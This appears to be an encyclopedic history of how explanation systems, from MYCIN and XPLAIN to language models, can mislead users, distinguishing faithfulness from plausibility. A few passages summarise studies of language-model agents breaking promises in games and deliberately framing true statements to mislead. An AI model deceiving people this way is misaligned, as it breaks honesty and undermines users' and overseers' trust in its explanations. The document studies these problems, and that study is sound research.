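# Misleading self-explanation by machines: a history of the concern, from expert systems to language models

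## What counts as a misleading self-explanation

A self-explanation is a computer system's readable account of why it produced an output or asked a question. For example, a medical program may print the rule that led it to ask for a patient's age, or a chatbot may follow a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons. Engineers have built such accounts into advice-giving programs since the early 1970s, because people who must act on advice want grounds for accepting or rejecting it. But a program can give sound advice and still print an account that gives the reader a wrong idea of how it reached that advice.

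Describing such a case requires distinguishing four things. The process is the computation that led to the result. The output is that result, such as a diagnosis, a refusal or a question to the user. The account is the text or picture that purports to describe the process. The reader is whoever uses the account, and a programmer and a patient may draw opposite conclusions from the same line.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to the people who read it, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the two definitions side by side in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because, they complained, many researchers in natural language processing conflated them. The vocabulary has never settled, and other authors write "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy"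 for faithfulness and "persuasiveness" for plausibility.

### Faithful without being plausible, and the reverse

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of an explanation that is plausible but not necessarily faithful comes from a text generator attached to a trained model. The generator learns from human-written explanations what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to the model's computation. Camburu (2020) describes the opposite case in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. One could explain any decision of a neural network by writing out the full chain of functions it applied, but this explanation would be useless to people despite being perfectly faithful.

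An explanation can help people without being faithful to how a system reached its answer, so helpfulness is a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated this by inventing a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly is no better, because they would need to know how the model worked, and then they would not need the explanation.

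Plausibility and faithfulness can go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them on two datasets, with larger models tending to do better on both, though a language model scored the plausibility and the paper cautions that the sample was small. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), however, warns that demand for user-friendly products rewards explanations that please users, possibly making them less accurate. Even if the two properties correlate across models, a reader can infer little from that about whether a particular explanation is faithful.

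Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the process it describes must lose some information, so Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs.

### A loan refused because of a postcode

In this invented example, a lender's program decides on home loans. It awards points for income, length of employment and low debt, and normally approves anyone with 60 points or more. Rule 14 overrides the total and refuses a loan for any house whose postcode is on list B, which the lender drew up because it cannot insure houses in districts that flood. One applicant scores 71, after losing 9 points for a car loan, but the program refuses her because the postcode of the house she wants to buy is on list B.

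Suppose a loan-scoring program rejects an applicant and prints "Your income is too low," although her income earned full points. The reason is false but plausible, because lenders do turn people down for low income. She may wait a year for a pay rise and apply again without having improved her chances.

Suppose instead the program prints "Your car loan reduced your score." This is true but omits the decisive factor. The applicant will infer that paying off the car would change the decision, but the program would refuse her even with 80 points.

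"Rule 14: postcode on list B" names the decisive step but not its purpose. An employee who knows what list B is for needs nothing more. The applicant will probably guess that her neighbours default on their debts, and she will not think to look for flood insurance of her own. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, repeats a real example from MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections. One of its rules excluded the drug tetracycline for children under seven but did not include the reason, which is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. An account of this sort can be faithful to everything the program did and still mislead a reader, so "misleading" covers more than "unfaithful".

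Finally, the program might print "We refuse applicants who score below 60." This is correct as a general description and may fit nearly every refusal the lender makes, but it does not fit hers. Camburu distinguishes explanations of a single decision from explanations of a whole model, and warns against inferring the first from the second, because a simple description of a complicated model can hardly capture all its irregularities.

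American credit law draws the same distinctions. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rules on refusal notices from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered and to include every principal one. If an automatic rule like rule 14 caused the refusal, the lender must name that specific factor. It need not explain how or why the factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. A reason that is too broad also breaks the rules. According to an appendix, in the copy that CustomsMobile publishes, a lender that looks only at bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

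A faithful account can still be false. Suppose a clerk mistyped a postcode when compiling list B, so the program prints "Rule 14 excludes your postcode because houses there flood" to an applicant whose house stands on a hill. The statement about floods is false, but the account is faithful because the program did apply that rule and the lender did adopt it for that reason. An account can also be true but unfaithful. Suppose the house has a collapsing roof, and the program prints that the building is worth less than the loan. That is true and a good ground for refusal, but the program holds no data about roofs and cannot have used it. Camburu uses "correctness" to mean that an explanation gives a sound argument for the answer, regardless of what the model did. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, draw the same distinction for language models, which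 can answer wrongly and explain the wrong answer faithfully. Such an explanation is useful because an applicant who learns that the program has put her on a flood plain can send the lender a map to correct the error.

### Whether misleading requires an intention

The program's explanation can mislead the applicant even if nobody at the lender meant to fool her and the program has no intentions. Deception, on the standard philosophical view that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises, is intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief. The dictionary definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes before criticising it, also includes an intention to deceive. "Misleading" is a looser word that requires no intention, so a badly placed road sign can mislead drivers.

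Most writers on machine explanation use the looser sense, partly to avoid a dispute about whether programs have beliefs and goals. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) defines even deception without requiring a literal goal of deceiving. Under its definition, a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. Even this definition is too narrow to cover the loan example, because the cryptic line about list B is just a poor explanation and promotes no outcome.

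Well-meaning designers regularly produce poor explanations. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of lava and rolling boulders. The robots behaved identically. Two described their actions in words, and the third displayed its estimates of how good each available move was, as unlabelled numbers. Participants with a background in AI found the number robot the hardest to understand but rated it more intelligent. Participants without that background took the fact that they could not understand it as a sign of intelligence. The experimenters had shown the numbers in good faith and had not expected either reaction. Ehsan and Riedl call such effects "explainability pitfalls" to distinguish them from "dark patterns", which are tricks that designers play on users deliberately.

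In practice, a test that demands evidence of intention may also miss most of the harm. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examined 20,428 cases in which language-model agents broke promises in games, and scored how far each agent's written reasoning showed awareness of the deceit. For most models, the majority of cases scored low. (Another language model assigned the scores from the written reasoning alone, which may not be faithful.) Effects are easier to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation "highly misleading" when several predictor models read it and all of them wrongly predict the explained model's behaviour. This happened with about 7% of explanations from frontier models and about 15% from two small ones. Because the predictors were models, the figures do not show how often a person would be misled.

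Researchers still use the stricter sense when they want to separate deceit from error. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) scores a mistaken answer as deception only when there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. It also scores true statements as deception when a model deliberately frames them to leave a false impression. The distinction affects repair, since retraining a model that miscalculates is a different job from dealing with one that hides something. It seems best to use "misleading" for an account's effect on its reader and "deceptive" only where there is evidence of an attempt to mislead.

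### Three kinds of system and the records they keep

A rule-based expert system stores knowledge as if-then statements, which its builders usually obtain by questioning human experts. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them. MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules whose conclusions bore on that goal and checked their conditions through further rules or questions to the doctor. It recorded the rules it used, and the explanation was that record translated into English. The invented loan program is a small system of this type, and its log would contain the line "rule 14". Southwick notes that such a log also contains rules that exist only for bookkeeping or speed, and that it lacks the expert's reasons for a rule if the programmer did not write them down.

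A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes them on. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little over many examples until the outputs are right. A network that learned from the lender's past decisions might refuse the same applicant, with the influence of her postcode spread over thousands of weights. Engineers can save a complete record of the intermediate numbers, but no entry in it reads "rule 14". A readable account has to come from a separate method that probes the finished network, or from an extra component that learns to write explanations alongside the answers. Camburu trained components of the second kind on about 570,000 explanations written by people, and found that the best of the resulting models could produce explanations that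 contradicted one another. Such a contradiction shows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in how the network decides or in how it describes its decisions.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece, adding it to the text and processing the longer text again. If someone asks it why it refused a loan, it produces the reasons by the same procedure that produced the refusal. The only records left afterwards are the text and, if somebody saved them, the network's unreadable numbers. The text can look like a log of the decision, but the explanation in it is further output from the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue from this that language models lack access to the process behind their answers, and that their explanations are therefore unlikely to be genuine introspection.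 This inference from how the models work needs testing. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called chain of thought, is a harder case because the model processes that text again while producing the answer, so the text may be part of the process it purports to describe.

### A short chronology

- 1973: The first journal article on MYCIN appears. Its RULE command prints the rule behind a question. In the same year, as the MYCIN team recalls in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, G. Anthony Gorry argues that a program for medical experts must explain its actions in terms a physician can understand.
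- 1975–1977: Two further MYCIN papers describe the commands WHY and HOW, which let a user move up and down the chain of reasoning.
- 1981: William Swartout presents XPLAIN, which generates an advice program and records the principles behind each part of it.
- 1983: William Clancey, having tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules, shows that they lack the knowledge that justifies them.
- 2016: Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin publish LIME, which explains a single prediction of a complex model by fitting a simple model around it.
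- 2017: Herman, in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations from persuasive ones.
- 2020: Jacovi and Goldberg call for researchers to evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility.
- 2022: Wei and colleagues prompt language models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.
- 2023: Turpin and colleagues, and separately Lanham and colleagues, test whether that reasoning is faithful.
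- 2026: Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations also by whether people can act on them, while holding that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

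## Explanations read from the program's own record: MYCIN

A trace explanation is a program's translation of its record of the steps it executed. MYCIN established the lasting form of this kind of explanation. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes MYCIN's task as choosing antibiotics for bacteremia, an infection of the blood. The team later added rules for meningitis.

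### A debugging command becomes WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. Each question MYCIN asked was prompted by a rule, so Edward Shortliffe, who was writing his dissertation on the program, added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team agreed at its weekly meetings that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. They wrote a translator, and by 1973 the RULE command displayed the current rule in English.

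In an essay that year, Gorry called for more than RULE offered. His group at MIT had built a program that gave advice on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, a method of weighing the probabilities and values of possible outcomes. The program made good decisions, but he thought the method too narrow to be the sole basis of a clinician's assistant. He wanted a program to identify the facts it used and the steps of its deduction, so that an expert could correct them. He also wanted users to find out easily what the program knew about a subject. RULE showed only one step of the reasoning. Randall Davis, who had since joined the Stanford team, renamed it WHY and made it repeatable, so that a user could follow the reasoning up to the program's topmost goal. He also added HOW, which let the user follow the reasoning back down.

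Davis did this work as part of TEIRESIAS, a program that helped medical experts correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer's help. *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter on TEIRESIAS, explains the reasoning behind the commands. The draft has no byline, but in its sample session the computer greets the expert as Dr. Davis.

Terry Winograd's earlier program SHRDLU, written in the early 1970s, simulated a robot that moved toy blocks. As Hasling, Clancey and Rennels note in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (1983), SHRDLU kept a history of its procedures and used it to explain why and how the robot had acted. Those procedures applied only to the world of blocks, so SHRDLU could not explain a move by a general principle.

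### From rule to English

MYCIN's Rule 009 uses the result of a gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups. If an organism is gram-negative and a coccus (a round bacterium), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. MYCIN stores the rule as a LISP expression that applies the function SAME to the stain and to the shape, and the function CONCLUDE to the identity, the value Neisseria and the number 800.

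Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that MYCIN's rule language had only 60 standard parts. Each part had a template with blanks that the translator filled with English phrases, so a new rule built from these parts needed no new explanatory text.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. Certainty factors run from −1 to 1 and are not probabilities. MYCIN combines the factors from different rules. In an example from *Explanation*, one rule gives 0.8 for a conclusion, another gives 0.2 against it, and the combined factor is 0.6.

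As MYCIN works, it builds a record called the history tree. Each node records a goal, such as identifying an organism, and how the program pursued it: the question it asked, the rules it tried, which of them succeeded, and why the others failed. If a rule needs a fact that MYCIN lacks, finding that fact becomes a new goal lower in the tree.

### Question 15

In the example that Scott and colleagues published, MYCIN's fifteenth question about a case is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN first restates this as a question about why it is important to determine the fact. It then replies that the fact will help to determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists three conditions that already hold: the organism is gram-negative, it is a rod, and it is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The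 second part gives the condition still to be settled, that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that holds too, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli. The rule also gives weak evidence (0.1) for another bacterium, Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up one goal, to finding the organism's identity. Rule 003 uses the category to do this. Because the blood culture came from a sterile source, the rule can compare the organism with the members of its family. Any member with the same need for oxygen becomes a candidate, with a certainty factor of 0.9. The printed English is clumsy here because it translates a table search piece by piece.

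Next the doctor types HOW 1.3, the number beside the statement that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). HOW 1.1 asks about the gram stain, and the reply is "You said so", with a pointer to question 11. This reply is as useful as the rules because it separates what the doctor told the program from what the program inferred, so a doctor who had typed the wrong stain could find the mistake.

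Users could also type questions in ordinary English, and the program answered these from the record too. If a user asked why MYCIN had not concluded that the organism was E. coli, when in fact it had, the program looked up the conclusion and explained how it had reached it, regardless of the question's wording.

### Whether the account matches the run

The case for believing these answers rests on how the program produces them, not on how convincing they sound. The English on the screen is translated from the same LISP expression that MYCIN evaluates, and the history tree records each rule as MYCIN tries it. A rule therefore appears in a HOW answer because it ran, and the account matches what the program did. *Explanation* ranks accuracy above comprehensibility and ease of use, and admits that the builders had to resist a temptation to "dress things up just a bit".

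The best-supported claim is that the rule MYCIN showed was the rule it ran. The program translated the rule into English afresh each time, so when someone edited a rule, its English changed too. Rule 037 happens to illustrate this. In another example from Scott and colleagues, evidently from a different version of the rules, its first condition tests whether the organism's category is unknown instead of testing the gram stain.

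But the English could still give a wrong impression. MYCIN treats an ordinary condition, such as "the gram stain is negative", as true whenever its certainty factor is above 0.2. It then prints the condition under the words "It has already been established that", though few doctors would call a fact established on so little evidence. Users see the number only if they ask HOW. For some less common tests, TEIRESIAS also printed the numerical definition, because users had found the stock phrases unclear. For example, "not known with certainty" meant a factor of at least 0.2 but less than 1.

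The numbers could also mislead. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found that the factors in many rules mixed how likely a disease was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. A disease that doctors must not miss could therefore score higher than its likelihood warranted, yet the printout still labeled the score "evidence".

The record was also less complete than the argument requires. MYCIN did much of its drug selection in LISP code outside the rules, where it tried to cover the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects. WHY and HOW could not access that code, although the final recommendation depended on it. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up phase with its own mechanisms, and users who explored it could find operations that made little sense to them. Hasling and colleagues point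 out that WHY names the rule that needs a fact but does not explain why MYCIN asked the doctor for that fact. MYCIN may have tried and failed to infer it, or it may always ask about such facts first.

The argument is weakest for the rule interpreter, the code that decides which rules to try and when to stop. Scott and colleagues report that they did not try to have the explanation routines read this code. Instead, programmers wrote their own knowledge of it into routines called specialists, each of which answered one type of question. According to *Explanation*, almost any change to how the program controlled its reasoning meant rewriting the explanation routines to match.

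In one of the chapter's dialogues, the answer to a HOW question lists Rule 115 as one that MYCIN will try later. If a programmer changed the interpreter to stop after the first strong conclusion but left the explanation routine alone, the routine would still list Rule 115. Every rule on the screen would still be a correct translation, but the description of what the program was going to do would be false. Neither work reports that this happened, but only the programmers' care prevented it.

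Where the record covered the reasoning, an expert could use it as Gorry had hoped. In the sample session in *Explanation*, MYCIN suggests E. coli and Pseudomonas for a 34-year-old man with a blood infection, and the expert rejects Pseudomonas. The printed rule shows that MYCIN suggested it partly because the organism's category was unknown. HOW then lists two rules that could have supplied the category and shows why each failed. One required the patient to have caught the infection in hospital, and he had not. The expert concludes that a rule is missing and starts to add one. Someone had deleted a rule to create the fault, so the session demonstrates the method but not how often it works. TEIRESIAS listed failed rules only during debugging, so doctors using the program saw less of what had happened than the people who maintained it.

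### Two assumptions behind TEIRESIAS

The TEIRESIAS work was unusually open about the assumptions behind trace explanations. *Explanation* starts by assuming that a recap of a program's actions can explain them if it has the right level of detail. A chess program that justifies a move as "the best choice" reveals almost nothing about how it chose, but a list of every operation inside the processor would be too detailed for a reader to follow the game. The recap must also account for everything the program does, which is hard if its operations have side effects.

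TEIRESIAS let users adjust the level of detail in its explanations. It measured the length of each reasoning step as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a factor of 1 and so a length of 0. With base-10 logarithms, a factor of 0.8 gives a length of about 0.1, and a factor of 0.2 gives about 0.7. Typing "WHY 4" moved the user about four-tenths of the way to the topmost goal and skipped the steps in between. The chapter calls the measure very rough, since certainty factors are not probabilities and the formula does not account for what the user knows. A definition counts as no information, though a newcomer might learn more from it than from any other step.

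The chapter also assumes that there is some framework in which the observer can make sense of the program's actions. For MYCIN, the framework was the tree of goals. The chapter illustrates where this assumption fails with a hypothetical program that diagnoses patients using Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If a doctor interrupted the program while it was computing probabilities and asked what it was doing, it could show its arithmetic in more or less detail. No level of detail would help a doctor who did not know the method, because the program is not meant to reason as doctors do. This would be true even if the program diagnosed very well and its record was perfectly accurate. The chapter concludes that builders have to plan for explanation from the start, since they cannot add it to a finished system.

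The example is not decisive, because a Bayesian program could list the symptoms that most raised or lowered the probability of each disease, and many doctors could follow such a list. But the list would be an interpretation of the calculation rather than a replay of it, so somebody would have to check that it was fair.

Whether MYCIN itself passes the test is also less clear than the chapter suggests. The chapter argues that doctors should find the rules easy to understand because experts wrote them to formalise their own knowledge, and because reasoning backwards from a goal is fairly intuitive, though it adds that nobody had tried to prove this formally. When Clancey studied the rules closely, he found reasons to doubt that doctors would understand them easily.

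### What the rules leave out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN team in 1975. He later built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules and explanation routines to teach medical students, and was surprised by how little the routines could do for a student. MYCIN solved problems well, but the people who wrote its rules had not recorded their reasons for them.

Rule 535 concludes that an alcoholic patient with bacterial meningitis may be infected with Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) or E. coli (0.2). One of its conditions is that the patient is over 17. This condition comes before the one about alcoholism, and its only purpose is to keep MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks. Clancey calls it a screening clause, but nothing in the rule distinguishes it from the medical conditions. If a sixteen-year-old patient drinks heavily and the doctor asks why MYCIN did not use Rule 535, it will answer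 that the condition about age was false. That is true, but the doctor may infer that drinking does not raise the risk at sixteen, which the rule's author never claimed.

Students can make a similar mistake about the order of MYCIN's questions. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflect only the order in which people entered the rules. If it tries Rule 535 before Rule 543, which concerns steroids, it will ask about drinking before it asks about steroids. A student might look for a medical reason for this, since doctors often have one for the order of their questions. But the order of conditions within a rule often does follow a plan. Rule 543 checks that the infection is meningitis before checking whether the meningitis is bacterial, because its author was working from the general to the specific. MYCIN cannot explain either kind of order, so a student cannot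 tell which one was planned.

Clancey also analysed the rule against giving tetracycline to young children, which doesn't state the reason, that the drug can discolour their teeth. A doctor who knows this reason can recognise when to break the rule, such as when the infection could kill the child, but nothing in the rule itself indicates that an exception might be justified.

It is hard to know how much of the missing reason to supply, because a chain of causes has no natural end. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on from discoloured teeth to the chemistry of how the drug binds to growing bone, but most readers would lose interest long before that. Clancey thought that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already know. Even an inaccurate explanation can help them. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign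 of bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, but Clancey still considered it a useful aid to memory.

### When an accurate trace misleads

MYCIN makes no false statement in any of Clancey's cases. Hasling and colleagues list several limitations of MYCIN's explanations but still call them an accurate picture of what the system is doing. A defender could add that MYCIN restated each WHY before answering it, so that users could see how it had interpreted their question. *Explanation* concedes that a user might mean "why ask about that now?" or "why ask about that instead of something else?", and that TEIRESIAS could not answer either question.

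The restatement is a weaker safeguard than it appears. It is worded as a question about why it is "important" to determine a fact, but Clancey explains that inside the program, WHY means only which rule uses the fact and what that rule draws a conclusion about. A rule can use a fact for reasons unrelated to medical importance, as Rule 535 uses age. A user who takes the restatement literally may therefore mistake a programming convenience for medical reasoning.

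MYCIN's explanations were mostly faithful to its steps but were a poor guide to the reasons behind them, so they were most likely to mislead people who knew little about infections. A specialist will see at once that the condition about age is there to avoid a silly question, but a student may not. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes the missing reasons as an especially severe limitation in teaching, where one cannot assume that users already know most of the rules and only need reminding.

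### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey's remedy was to write down the knowledge that rule authors had left implicit, under three headings. Strategy is the plan for ordering goals and questions, for example by considering common causes before unusual ones. Structure is the set of classifications, such as the division of infections into types, that connects a general plan to particular medical rules. Support is the reason a rule is sound. The support for the steroids rule is that steroids weaken the immune response and leave the patient open to bacteria that normally live in the body.

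Clancey wrote a program to justify MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it set aside the screening clause and explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. A student could learn from this explanation, but it justified the rule without describing MYCIN's reasoning, because MYCIN had used none of it to reach the diagnosis. Clancey did not want to fix this by making MYCIN reason through every cause, because doctors cannot directly confirm many of the steps and working through them all for each patient would be slow.

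Strategy is easier to explain faithfully because a program can execute it. Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's rule base as a new program, NEOMYCIN, after spending many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for. NEOMYCIN keeps its diagnostic plan in separate metarules, which choose what to do next. The version that Hasling and colleagues describe has 74 metarules organised into 30 tasks, and none of them mentions medicine. If the user types WHY when NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient, Mary, has been in hospital recently, it replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into her medical history, and that it still has general questions to ask. This is still a trace explanation, but the trace includes the plan because the program now runs the plan.

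NEOMYCIN still could not explain why its metarules came in a particular order or what justified them. It also changed its vocabulary to suit the reader. Where a programmer would read that a symptom "triggers" a hypothesis, a doctor would read that the symptom "is strongly associated with" it. The doctor's version replaces a description of what the program does when it is given the symptom with a claim about the disease, and the doctor has no way to notice the change. The claim may well be true, since a doctor would probably choose strongly associated symptoms as triggers.

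### Clancey's second thoughts

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, published ten years after the original article, Clancey (1993) stood by his three headings but had changed his mind about support. He had once seen support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but now wrote that people can produce any number of rationalizations for or against a rule as circumstances change. He preferred to record a design rationale, which would describe how the previous version had fallen short in use.

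He also saw a drawback in making everything explicit. NEOMYCIN has a metarule for asking a general question before a specific one. A programmer could replace this rule with the exact conditions that justify it, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. The program would then have to collect more information before applying the rule, and might fail to apply it in other situations where it would have helped.

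In 1975 Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought the label should have described them as the team's representations of what three of its doctors knew. He had also come to agree with the researcher Etienne Wenger that no system is a "glass box" in itself, because its transparency depends on how its design fits the practices of the people who use it. Had he held this view in 1975, he would have experimented with MYCIN in the medical school before building GUIDON. He would have shown students cases that it handled well, then challenged them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and to explain why.

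## Explanations written apart from the program: Swartout and fidelity

William Swartout ran into the same problem as Clancey while working at MIT on a program that advised doctors about a heart drug. The program could describe its steps but could not give the medical reasons for them. A programmer could have typed in the reasons by hand, but Swartout objected in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that the program's explanations might then stop matching what it did. This may be the earliest explicit statement of that concern in print.

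### The Digitalis Advisor and its users

Digitalis is a group of drugs, originally from foxglove, that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. The helpful dose is close to the poisonous one, and patients vary widely in how much they tolerate. In the 1970s Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Gorry had earlier called for programs that explain themselves to physicians. The Advisor lowered the dose in advance for patients with conditions that made them sensitive to the drug. The doctor then reported how the patient had responded, and the program adjusted the next dose.

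In 1977 Swartout gave the Advisor routines that translated its code into English. One of their explanations describes the calcium check. If the patient's blood calcium is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, the program sets the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, which cuts the dose by a quarter, and adds hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood) to its list of reasons. Otherwise it sets the factor to 1.00 and removes hypercalcemia from the list.

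A doctor could also type "why?" when the program prompted for the calcium level. The program then displayed its top goal (to begin therapy), a step toward that goal (checking sensitivities), and the current part of that step (checking the sensitivity due to calcium). MYCIN's WHY command moved up through its goals in much the same way.

In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the Advisor and asked questions aloud as they thought of them. Swartout answered the questions himself and recorded the conversations. He used the transcripts to roughly classify the questions, but he did not analyze them formally, so the trials cannot show how often people asked each kind.

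Some users asked about the program's methods, such as how it calculated the target amount of drug in the body. The 1977 routines could answer these questions. Others wanted a justification, or the reason a step is sound. One user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis even when it is not heart surgery. The Advisor could not give this reason, although it could make the reduction.

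Users were also unsure what some of the program's questions meant. The program asked whether a patient's renal function was stable, and one user did not know how to answer for kidneys that worked badly but were not getting worse. Swartout set this problem aside in his later work.

### The argument against canned text

Canned text is an explanation that a programmer writes in advance and the computer displays when the matching part of the program runs. Error messages are the simplest kind. In Swartout's example, a program for treating adults prints that the patient is too young if someone tries to use it for an infant. A programmer can also attach a sentence to every part of a program. The Advisor could have given its users medical reasons this way, because a programmer can type whatever a doctor might want to read.

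Swartout's argument starts from the fact that the sentence and the code are separate. A programmer can rewrite either the calcium check or the sentence attached to it without changing the other.

Nothing forces the explanation and the program to change together. Swartout doesn't say this directly, but the reason is in another of his complaints, that the computer has no model of what the text means. It processes any string of characters in much the same way, so the program runs just as well when a sentence in the explanation is false.

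He concludes that it is difficult to guarantee consistency between "what the program does and what it claims to do".

Suppose a programmer attaches this sentence to the calcium check: "I cut the dose by a quarter when calcium is above 10." Later the cardiologists decide that the cut should start at 11 and be only a fifth. The programmer changes both numbers in the code but forgets to update the sentence. A doctor treating a patient whose calcium is 10.5 then reads the sentence, assumes the program has already allowed for the calcium, and sees no need to lower the dose by hand. But the program now recommends the full dose of 0.25 mg, where the old version would have recommended about 0.19 mg. The sentence is invented, but the numbers are real, and Swartout's later version of the Advisor used a threshold of 11 and a factor of 0.8.

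Swartout argues that nothing guarantees that canned text matches the program. He does not show that such text is usually wrong, and he reports no case in which it had drifted. A sentence may be accurate when written, and a careful team could recheck every sentence whenever it changed the code. He grants that canned text is easy to provide for a small program, and he credits Kastner, Weiss and Kulikowski with good explanations from a mixture of canned text and translated code, in a program that selected treatments in one narrow field. But the work of checking grows with the size of the program and the number of edits, and a user cannot tell from the screen whether anyone has done it. The hand-written routines that described how MYCIN controlled its reasoning had the same weakness.

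Swartout had two further objections to canned text, which concern its usefulness more than its accuracy. The first was that programmers must anticipate every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. The second was that the program does not represent the meaning of its text, so it can hardly draw an analogy with an earlier answer or explain the same thing in more or less detail.

### Matching the code without justifying it

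Translating the code into English, as MYCIN did with its rules, avoids the problem of a programmer changing the code and forgetting to update the sentence that explains it. Swartout writes that consistency between explanation and code "is assured" because the explanation reflects the code directly.

Explanations generated from the program can still mislead. Swartout points out that variable names pass into the English almost unchanged, so each name is a small piece of canned text. If a programmer started using the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to hold a combined reduction for calcium and potassium, and did not rename it, the explanation would still give the right numbers and the right order of steps, but it would attribute the whole reduction to calcium.

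An explanation can also match the code but give a doctor very little information. The Advisor's account of how it handled myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, lists four actions. The program added myxedema to one list of conditions, removed it from another, set a factor of reduction to 0.67, and added myxedema to its reasons. Three of these are record keeping, and the doctor has to work out from the 0.67 that the dose is going down by a third.

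Swartout's main complaint was that explanations produced by translating a program's code contain no justification. To write the calcium check, a programmer needs to know that high calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, but the program can run the check without that knowledge. Swartout compares the program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Translating the code can't supply the reason for the check because the code doesn't contain it.

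Builders therefore seemed to have to choose between text that gave reasons but might not match the program and text that matched the program but gave no reasons. Swartout wrote in the abstract of *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that systems that translate their code typically cannot justify it without resorting to canned text.

### XPLAIN, a program that writes the advice program

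Swartout's solution was to give the computer enough medical knowledge to write the advice program itself, and to have it record how it did so. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) gives the fullest description of the resulting system, which has five parts.

The domain model holds facts about the heart and the drug digitalis, mostly as a network of causes. Low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each increase automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a disturbance of the heartbeat. The model marks this outcome as dangerous but contains nothing about how to prevent it. Swartout likens the model to what medical students learn in class during their first two years, before they watch experienced doctors at work.

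**The domain principles** hold the practical methods. The principle for anticipating drug toxicity combines that goal with a domain rationale and a prototype method. The rationale is a pattern to look for in the model: some finding causes a dangerous change that the drug also causes. The method is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and otherwise maintain it. "Finding" and "drug" are blanks, so the principle could also be used for other drugs.

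The writer is an automatic programmer. It starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks this into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It then searches the domain model for everything that fits the pattern in the principle for that goal. High calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle all fit. For each match, the writer fills in the blanks in the principle to produce a specific instruction.

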